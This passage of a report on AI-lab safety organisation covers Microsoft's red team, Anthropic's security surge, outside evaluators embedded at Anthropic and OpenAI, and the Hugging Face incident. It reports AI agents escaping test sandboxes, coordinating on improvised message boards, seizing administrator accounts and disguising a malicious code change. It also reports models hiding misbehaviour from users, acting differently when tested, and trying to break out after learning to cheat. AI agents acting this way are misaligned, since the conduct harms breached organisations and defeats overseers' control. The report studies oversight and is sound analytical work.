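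In early August, after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company calls critical. Someone inside OpenAI could evidently still hold a model back. OpenAI had not said who made the decision, so it could be credited to either the new arrangement or the old team's earlier work.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers by 8 October. This case belongs with the response to the break-in. On 18 November the company published a fuller account of how it makes decisions, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine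 the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

A review group like this can consider the findings on biology, hacking and self-improvement together without a standing Preparedness team. But it depends on what the specialists bring to it, and OpenAI's wording allows for decisions that never reach the group. The three stages are consistent with either version of the August story. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back to meet its safety standards. This shows that the process can stop a release, but outsiders can learn little from it about which part of the company asked to hold the model back.

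### Microsoft's central team and its borrowed experts

Microsoft has had a central AI red team since 2018, which attacks the company's own AI products to find out how they fail. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of these operations. The team describes every attack in the same terms, covering who might carry it out, what weakness it uses and what harm follows. This lets the team compare a chatbot with an image generator, which would be harder if each product group tested only its own work.

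The red team brings in specialists instead of trying to employ every kind of expert. An AI model can judge fairly well whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons, so specialists assess those answers. The team also needs people who know other languages and cultures, because a test written in English for American users can miss a harm elsewhere. In this report's terms, the red team is the permanent core and the specialists are mission modules. The red team looks for failures and the product's developers repair them, sometimes over several rounds.

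Since the paper appeared, Microsoft has handed part of this work to product developers. In April 2025 it released a preview of an automated testing agent, built on the red team's open-source software, that developers can run themselves. This moves routine attack testing to the product teams and lets the central team spend more time on unfamiliar problems. Developers may then be choosing the tests for their own products, so someone else has to check that the tests are hard enough.

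Microsoft staff wrote the paper about their own red team. They report useful findings, including an outdated component in a video-processing application that let an attacker reach internal systems. They had no similar company without a red team for comparison, and the number of operations gives little indication of how many failures the team missed.

### Moving product engineers into security

A small core team with borrowed experts works for testing one product at a time. Anthropic faced a larger problem in early April 2026, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using many more autonomous agents, and the company was adding computer systems quickly.

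Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved researchers from model training to security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Through this effort, the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, retired old configurations, and improved its monitoring of its machines.

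Some of these changes would have been hard for a security team to make alone, because the people who built a service know what will break when its access rules change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly says that many of the company's public safety goals need people from different departments to work together.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for ten weeks, the effort took 1,500 engineer-weeks, equivalent to about 29 people working for a year. The company could hardly have hired 29 permanent security engineers and had them productive by June, but they would have stayed after the effort ended.

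Anthropic does not say what training the engineers received, which affects what they could safely do. A product engineer who already knows the company's software should need less time than the three to nine months that Google's new hires take to go on call, but ten weeks is probably better suited to repairing familiar systems than to leading the response to an intrusion. Anthropic also does not give the number of researchers or exact return dates, or say what the exit criteria were and who judged whether a team had met them. Exit criteria keep people from leaving a job half done, but if each team judges its own work, engineers who want their old projects back have a reason to call it finished too early.

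ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment of engineers as part of Anthropic's response to incidents it disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during outside tests. According to Anthropic's dates, however, the effort began in April and was mostly over by July. It was a surge rather than a rotation, with the engineers on something like a secondment.

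In the incidents disclosed on 30 July, the models got onto the internet through another organisation's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially external ones. A large surge had strengthened the company's own systems but left a weak point at the boundary with its partners. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal their test environments by default, check them before each evaluation and monitor the runs as they happen.

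Much less is public about OpenAI's similar move. According to press reports by late September 2026, the company was moving about a quarter of its production engineers to security. OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of people moved, their training, the projects they left or a date for their return. The number can't be calculated from the reported share because the total number of production engineers is undisclosed.

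It is also unclear what triggered the reassignment. OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The discovery could have prolonged the reassignment but did not start it, because the first reports of the move came earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more likely cause. In September Brockman described a very painful reset of many processes after the break-in, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). The new controls that OpenAI announced in August had also taken a great deal of engineering, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company said they were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

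### What else changed at the same time

By 2027, OpenAI's specialists may have spent a year working closer to the engineers. If the company has fewer serious incidents that year, it will be hard to tell whether the reorganisation was the reason, because OpenAI changed a great deal else in the second half of 2026. It paused some training for two weeks and slowed other runs. It cut the computers that train its most advanced models off from the live internet and used more AI models to watch the ones in training and testing. Fortune reported that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Any of these changes could reduce incidents without the reorganisation. The effects of Anthropic's security surge in the spring are also hard to isolate, because its freeze on training environments began in the same month.

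Comparing the two companies would not separate these causes either, because they train different models, test them differently and have different staff. They also choose when to reorganise, often because they already expect trouble. Anthropic moved its engineers when it thought its defences were falling behind and then disclosed serious incidents in July, but this sequence does not show that the move caused the incidents.

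Anthropic tested what flawed training environments do to a model by deliberately training one on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree, so Anthropic could attribute the difference to the training. It has no similar comparison for measuring the effect of moving the 150 engineers off their products.

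The company is therefore cautious in its claims about the effort. It suspects that its quality control may have prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it missed may have contributed to the ones that happened. Both are reasonable guesses, but the company is judging the value of its own investment. OpenAI's denial in August has a similar limitation, because OpenAI had a reason to reassure the public and outsiders could not inspect the structure it described.

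Even a count of incidents can mislead, because it depends on how closely a company monitors its models. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. Closer monitoring finds misbehaviour that would once have gone unnoticed, so reported incidents could rise even as the models behave better. A company that stopped monitoring could report fewer incidents even if its models' behaviour had not improved.

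Companies could learn more from their next reorganisation if they started recording serious warnings some months before it. The record would show when someone raised each warning, who received it, who decided what to do, and how long it took to stop the run or fix the fault. Moving people in stages would also help. If the cyber specialists moved into engineering teams in January and the biologists in June, companies could roughly compare the two groups for five months.

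## Case reports: outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Nobody outside OpenAI could check its account of what had happened to the Preparedness team, though an embedded evaluator could in principle check such claims. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let such evaluators in during the autumn of 2026, on rather different terms.

When METR first tested models for the two companies, they gave it some non-public access and free computing credit but no formal commitments about what it could see, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. As late as January 2026, outside evaluators often got little time and limited access to models and information, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't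 specify what that means, so each company and evaluator had to negotiate their own terms.

### From scope to departure

Transluce has published fairly detailed conditions for its pilot at OpenAI, covering how the outside team gets access, what it does inside the company and how it reports.

The outside evaluators and the company first agree on a question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrow one, about how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating at the task). A narrow question helps the evaluators know which records to request, but it also gives the company a reason to refuse access to everything else.

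OpenAI then reviews and approves Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before the pilot starts. Some screening is sensible when outsiders will handle unreleased models, but it gives OpenAI a say over who assesses the company. It could also delay substitutions. If a team member drops out and OpenAI takes a week to approve a replacement, a six-week pilot loses a sixth of that person's time.

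OpenAI also provides computers and temporary desks, and pays for the computing the team uses. Working on the company's machines helps keep its secrets on its premises, which is a reasonable precaution because attackers target evaluators too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

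From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use). They can also run some of their own tests. For example, they could run a different deception test on a model that had passed OpenAI's evaluations, and search the old transcripts for anything those evaluations had missed.

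If the team needs more, it asks OpenAI, which decides whether to grant the request. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes disagreements first to a contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee.

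OpenAI receives the report before publication and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee gets the complete version, but Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased, so under these terms an assessor who had found the warning signs in it could have told the committee but not the public.

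The terms for assessors' departure are the least developed part of the arrangement. Neither Transluce's announcement nor the published summaries of Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI mention a cooling-off period, which is a fixed wait before an assessor may take a job with the company just assessed. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. If OpenAI approved the same people again, they would already know the records.

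### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 gives six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of Anthropic's model architecture.

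The last two exclusions could matter. After an incident, lawyers may direct a company's internal inquiry, and legal privilege could then cover the most useful account of what went wrong. Architecture can also affect safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less, and METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour. One of Reuters' sources said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

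Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. METR may also publicly describe any redactions Anthropic requires and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. For example, if METR concluded that a monitoring system misses some kinds of sabotage, and Anthropic removed the paragraph explaining how, METR could still publish the conclusion, say that its main evidence is missing and object to the removal. Readers would then know about the disagreement but could not settle it without seeing the removed paragraph.

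METR did similar work in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and assessed Anthropic's choices against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). For the new arrangement, METR has promised to report the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later version of the same story.

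METR is in the highest of the three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier cannot publish without approval. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. This lets Anthropic try out an evaluator on a small job, but SecureBio's chance of moving up depends on the company it is reviewing, which could discourage blunt criticism.

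Anthropic's other partner is the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. These investment figures don't show how many evaluators will work inside Anthropic.

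### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro reports that OpenAI promised access based on what each assessment needs. This could include checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, but no assessor automatically gets all of them.

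Apollo's pilot puts six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will look for *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, by checking four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
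- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. Its staff can examine relevant code, data and training runs, including the rewards the models received, and can query intermediate versions of a model. The agreement limits this access to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material simply because it is unfavourable.

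OpenAI's rules on talking to employees are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who is not on the list therefore cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. A month earlier, METR had proposed private staff interviews as one of the conditions for such work.

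Apollo can publish what an employee says in a permitted conversation only if OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal confirmation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo might be able to confirm this from the monitor's records. If the records are missing and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip and honest mistakes. It also makes access to records more important, because without them OpenAI decides whether the public hears what its employees have said.

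METR plans two assessments. The first looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training by reward and penalty), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The second is a test of monitoring, on which METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement. METR has tested company monitoring before in short placements. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and a team of one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's.

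Goodfire will do a different kind of work, helping OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire adds a useful skill to OpenAI's team but does not make OpenAI much more accountable to outsiders.

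The table compares the seven engagements on the terms public by the end of November 2026.

| Engagement | Team | Duration | Question | Access | Funding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Not disclosed | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to an employee's, with three exclusions | METR takes no payment | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
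| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Not disclosed | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not disclosed | Investment planned over five years | Model behaviour, alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's at first | Anthropic pays; each firm plans to invest at least $1 billion | More limited than METR's at first |
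| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Whether models subvert their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, periods and staff | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; no fee reported | Two reports; redactions; attestation for staff remarks |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not disclosed | 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
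| METR at OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Misbehaviour in one large training run; monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for that run | METR takes no payment | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Not disclosed | Mainly internal; some findings public |

Few results were available at that point. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it calls them external reviews, which it was already doing before its staff began working inside the company. Transluce was not due to start until December.

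### The case for arriving before the model is finished

Apollo argues that testing a finished model comes too late. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that by the time of release, outsiders can no longer watch misbehaviour emerge during training, and employees may have been using the model for some time.

Part of the difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, as earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found. A good final score might therefore reflect good behaviour or only good test-taking. Training records, which testers with access only to the released model cannot read, can help to tell these apart. For example, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

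A company can also train a model to score well on a particular test. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gives the example of tests that check whether a model resists being shut down. He says outsiders need the training data and evaluation logs to find out whether a company has done this.

Investigating three of Apollo's four claims likewise requires material held inside the company. The first requires training data and rewards, the third requires records of how employees used the models, and the fourth requires the models' unedited reasoning. An outsider could investigate the second, about strong tests, with access to the model alone.

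Outsiders stationed at OpenAI may not have been able to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, though many researchers, including Apollo's, believe they could have. OpenAI's own on-call staff left the test running after the alert in June, and an outside evaluator without authority to stop it could only have argued with them. Apollo's pilot covers agreed models and periods, so a similar test might fall outside its scope today.

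Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. An embedded team can choose better settings because it can see how employees actually use the model, but it still can't test every setting.

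How long outside evaluators stay also matters, because a model that enters training after they leave gets no outside scrutiny until the next team arrives. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do and how well its models are aligned. The two OpenAI pilots with published end dates, at six weeks and four months, fall short of continuous assessment, although either could lead to something longer.

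### What six people can cover

Jacob Krell, the security specialist who said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, gives the volume of material as his reason. Evaluators with access like an employee's have as much to read as employees produce, including internal risk reviews, training documents and incident reports. In Global Security Mag, he predicts that a team of six that also designs its own tests will spend most of its capacity keeping up with this material. He has seen security auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to check, then present the other areas as if they had checked them too.

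One answer to Krell's objection is to ask narrow questions. If Apollo's six people all work full time for four months, they provide 24 person-months, or six for each claim. That seems enough to examine one claim about selected models seriously. It would not be enough to cover everything OpenAI does, but Apollo does not propose to do that. METR's six people at Anthropic have a much broader subject, so Krell's objection applies more strongly to them.

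Evaluators can also let AI agents do some of the reading, as METR did in its investigation of the break-in. But someone has to check the agents' work, and the agents are often the same kind of system the evaluator is assessing.

Help from employees may save more time than either. A researcher who already knows that a training run went wrong can point evaluators to the right week of logs. Anyone at Anthropic who wants to can give METR's staff this kind of tip. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

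Krell would still rather have the METR arrangement than not. His test for the future is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both men were responding only to the announcement, because there were no findings to assess.

### Who chooses and who pays

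Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts think this threatens the evaluators' independence. A company could pick a lenient evaluator or not invite a harsh one back. No uniform rules apply, so evaluators negotiate from a weak position, which NPR describes as a lopsided power dynamic.

In at least one case, a reviewer chosen by the company has published a harsh finding and kept its access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of AI systems automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It also criticised the company's survey of its staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other faults. Anthropic gave METR more access a few months later. One case cannot show how often evaluators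 soften their reports, and there is no record of evaluators whom no company ever invited.

METR is also unusually free to criticise AI companies because they do not fund it. Its money comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Few organisations can work this way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem is partly money, because evaluators need a viable business model and someone has to pay for it.

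Accenture's business model creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay the firm to evaluate it, though Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also has other dealings with Anthropic. A pseudonymous blogger describes it as a customer for Anthropic's coding tool and a partner that helps other businesses adopt Claude (claudenews, 2026, *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*). The blog is a weak source for these details, but the concern is reasonable, because a finding that delayed a new Claude model could mean less work for Accenture's consultants.

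Anthropic defends the deal on the grounds that Accenture knows how businesses use AI and can apply that knowledge in its tests. The blogger adds that a small nonprofit cannot match the staff of a large consultancy. Both are good reasons to use Accenture for testing safeguards at scale, but less convincing reasons to rely on its judgement about whether Anthropic should stop a training run. Under Anthropic's own conditions, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it assesses. Accenture has many other clients, so it may meet that condition as worded, but a paid supplier can have a strong interest in a client without depending on it.

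### Altman's promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. Critics say the November agreements do not deliver it. Von Arx notes that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the break-in, called the September statement an awkward overpromise that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He also objects that OpenAI is hiring auditors for specific jobs.

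OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers in October. Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni told CNBC they believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its policies on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an approved list of employees is of little use to Apollo if the people on it will not talk freely.

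OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can seek formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

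These replies make a better case for the pilots than for the claim that they fulfill Altman's commitment. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with its host, writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view. He welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but insists that they do not meet the commitment.

Apollo also supports a narrow scope. Its principles propose that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, as its pilot does. But Apollo wants access like an employee's, so that it can find relevant evidence the company overlooked or chose not to share. If OpenAI selects the claims, models, records and people, it may be unable to hide a bad finding, but it can still keep evaluators from examining some questions. Transluce's second assessment, in 2027, will give an early indication of whether OpenAI will offer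 more than it did in the pilots.

### How many people the evaluators have

Even with perfect access, evaluators need enough qualified people to use it, and METR is taking on a lot of work at once. Between late September and early November 2026, it published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, the two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the test of OpenAI's monitoring. It also placed six people at Anthropic during those weeks, and by mid-November OpenAI had announced two more assessments with METR.

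Money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle to hiring, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR does not appear to have published how many posts it is trying to fill or how long hiring takes, so there is no first-hand measure of how hard it is for METR to recruit. The work requires people who can understand a frontier training run, whom AI companies presumably also want to hire.

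Confidentiality also limits how METR can use its staff. Its evaluation platform lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to examine, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). If the team at Anthropic falls behind, METR cannot simply assign a colleague to read transcripts for an afternoon. Moving someone straight from Anthropic to OpenAI could be even harder, because that person would know one company's secrets while working at its rival. An evaluation organization with 12 suitable people and two host companies may in practice have two separate teams of six.

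Apollo faces a similar staffing constraint. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported three people in its San Francisco office, with a goal of at least ten by the end of the year. The OpenAI pilot needs six. Apollo was offering visa sponsorship and internal transfers, so it could bring staff over from London, but that would leave gaps there. It was also opening an office in Washington and developing Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents for paying customers. The update described running evaluations as Apollo's second research priority, after studying how scheming arises. The six people spending four months at OpenAI will presumably have less time for that research, unless what they see in OpenAI's training records becomes part of it.

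## Case reports: assembling a response when AI agents cause harm

Apollo and Transluce could settle their terms before starting work. After an incident, a company has to stop the damage, find investigators and decide what they may see within a few days. The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR's team all published accounts of it.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

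OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before the break-in. OpenAI reports that the agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal software store in May. On 26 May some of them used the store to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and getting online without permission. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

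The on-call responders saw the board a month later, when they traced the 27 June alert to it. They let the test continue. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the store offline. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut the store down, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported the underlying weakness to JFrog, which makes the software.

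Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware that the message board existed. Responders had seen it more than a week earlier, but the information got lost in the *handover*, the transfer of information and responsibility from one person or shift to the next.

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

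The July response was a competent repair. The responders closed the hole they had found, saved evidence and warned the vendor. But they treated the agents like an intruder they had thrown out, even though OpenAI was about to restart the test. The response most clearly lacked an alignment specialist, who might have asked why the agents kept trying to leave the test and whether to restart it before anyone knew.

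Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, responders had already received two alerts, and neither led them to keep the tests off. A third alert would have helped only if it had reached someone who understood what the agents were doing and could stop them. OpenAI is working on a partial safeguard that would automatically end a test if the people on call do not answer a page quickly.

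### Two companies with half the evidence each

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a secondary account by Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Many of the agents had stopped running the day before, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face's own staff therefore handled the intrusion while it was happening, with support from outside forensic specialists.

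On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its investigators could, however, reconstruct what the intruder had done. By the time of the announcement, they were piecing together more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

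OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with its own tests, although less than two weeks earlier its responders had shut down agents for breaking into an internal system.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity linked to the software store. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had kept on an outside service, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. The two security teams had to talk to each other to connect these traces to OpenAI's agents.

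OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after they entered Hugging Face and a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. An AI company could shorten this delay by routinely checking whether the agents are its own whenever another organisation reports an attack by unidentified AI agents. Someone on the safety team would need access to the records of current tests, and a contact at the victim to check the findings with.

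### Containment

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. The response grew quickly as teams from across the company joined and reported to senior executives. Outside lawyers also joined, as did CrowdStrike and other specialists hired to assist them. Hiring investigators through lawyers can help a company keep the investigators' work confidential, so it does not replace an investigation that outsiders can read.

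Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. But on 29 July responders found and shut down another copy from the same family that was still in light use. Full containment took ten days from the first alert. The responders had the authority to switch models off but evidently lacked a complete list of where the models were running. A permanent core could keep such a list up to date between incidents.

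Containment also made the investigation harder. Because the main model was inaccessible, METR's team could read what it had written but could not question it or test it on a similar task. OpenAI kept an encrypted copy, so it could still run the model later under tight controls, but someone needs the authority to approve that.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

METR's team arrived on the evening of 29 July, nine days after OpenAI made the connection. It stayed until 31 July and returned on 5–6 August and 15–16 August. Three people working six days had at most 18 person-days on site to cover about 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 per person per day.

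The team spent some of that time on problems that OpenAI could have solved before they arrived. OpenAI's safety filters at first obstructed the team's AI analysts because the transcripts were full of hacking. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so during the second visit the team built a way to estimate them and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI's response would have benefited from an engineer assigned to prepare the data for outside investigators.

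The choice of transcripts mattered more, because OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could leave out agents that used the message board for other things. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for use of the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some the team already had. METR traced a random sample of messages to their authors and estimated that its final set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

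The AI analysts had something like a conflict of interest because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as harmless. The analyst did not make clear that this description was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by the analysts but isn't confident that it would have caught them. It thinks the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. A different company's model might have been a better choice for at least a sample of the reading.

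OpenAI set the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the escapes in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The team answered seven questions, including one, added at OpenAI's request, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. In its private report to OpenAI, the team quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

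Critics objected that the exercise depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI supplied the computing, decided what the team saw, could remove text and could choose not to invite anyone next time. Some said that nobody should call such a report independent and that the law should require access like the NTSB's after serious incidents. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its first access proved too limited. METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming and says the company made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

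The return visits show that OpenAI cooperated, but they also support the critics. The report would have been much weaker without the visits, and only OpenAI could decide whether they happened.

### A fast inquiry or a thorough one

On 28 July, the day before its team arrived, METR published a proposal for investigating serious misbehaviour by AI agents. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

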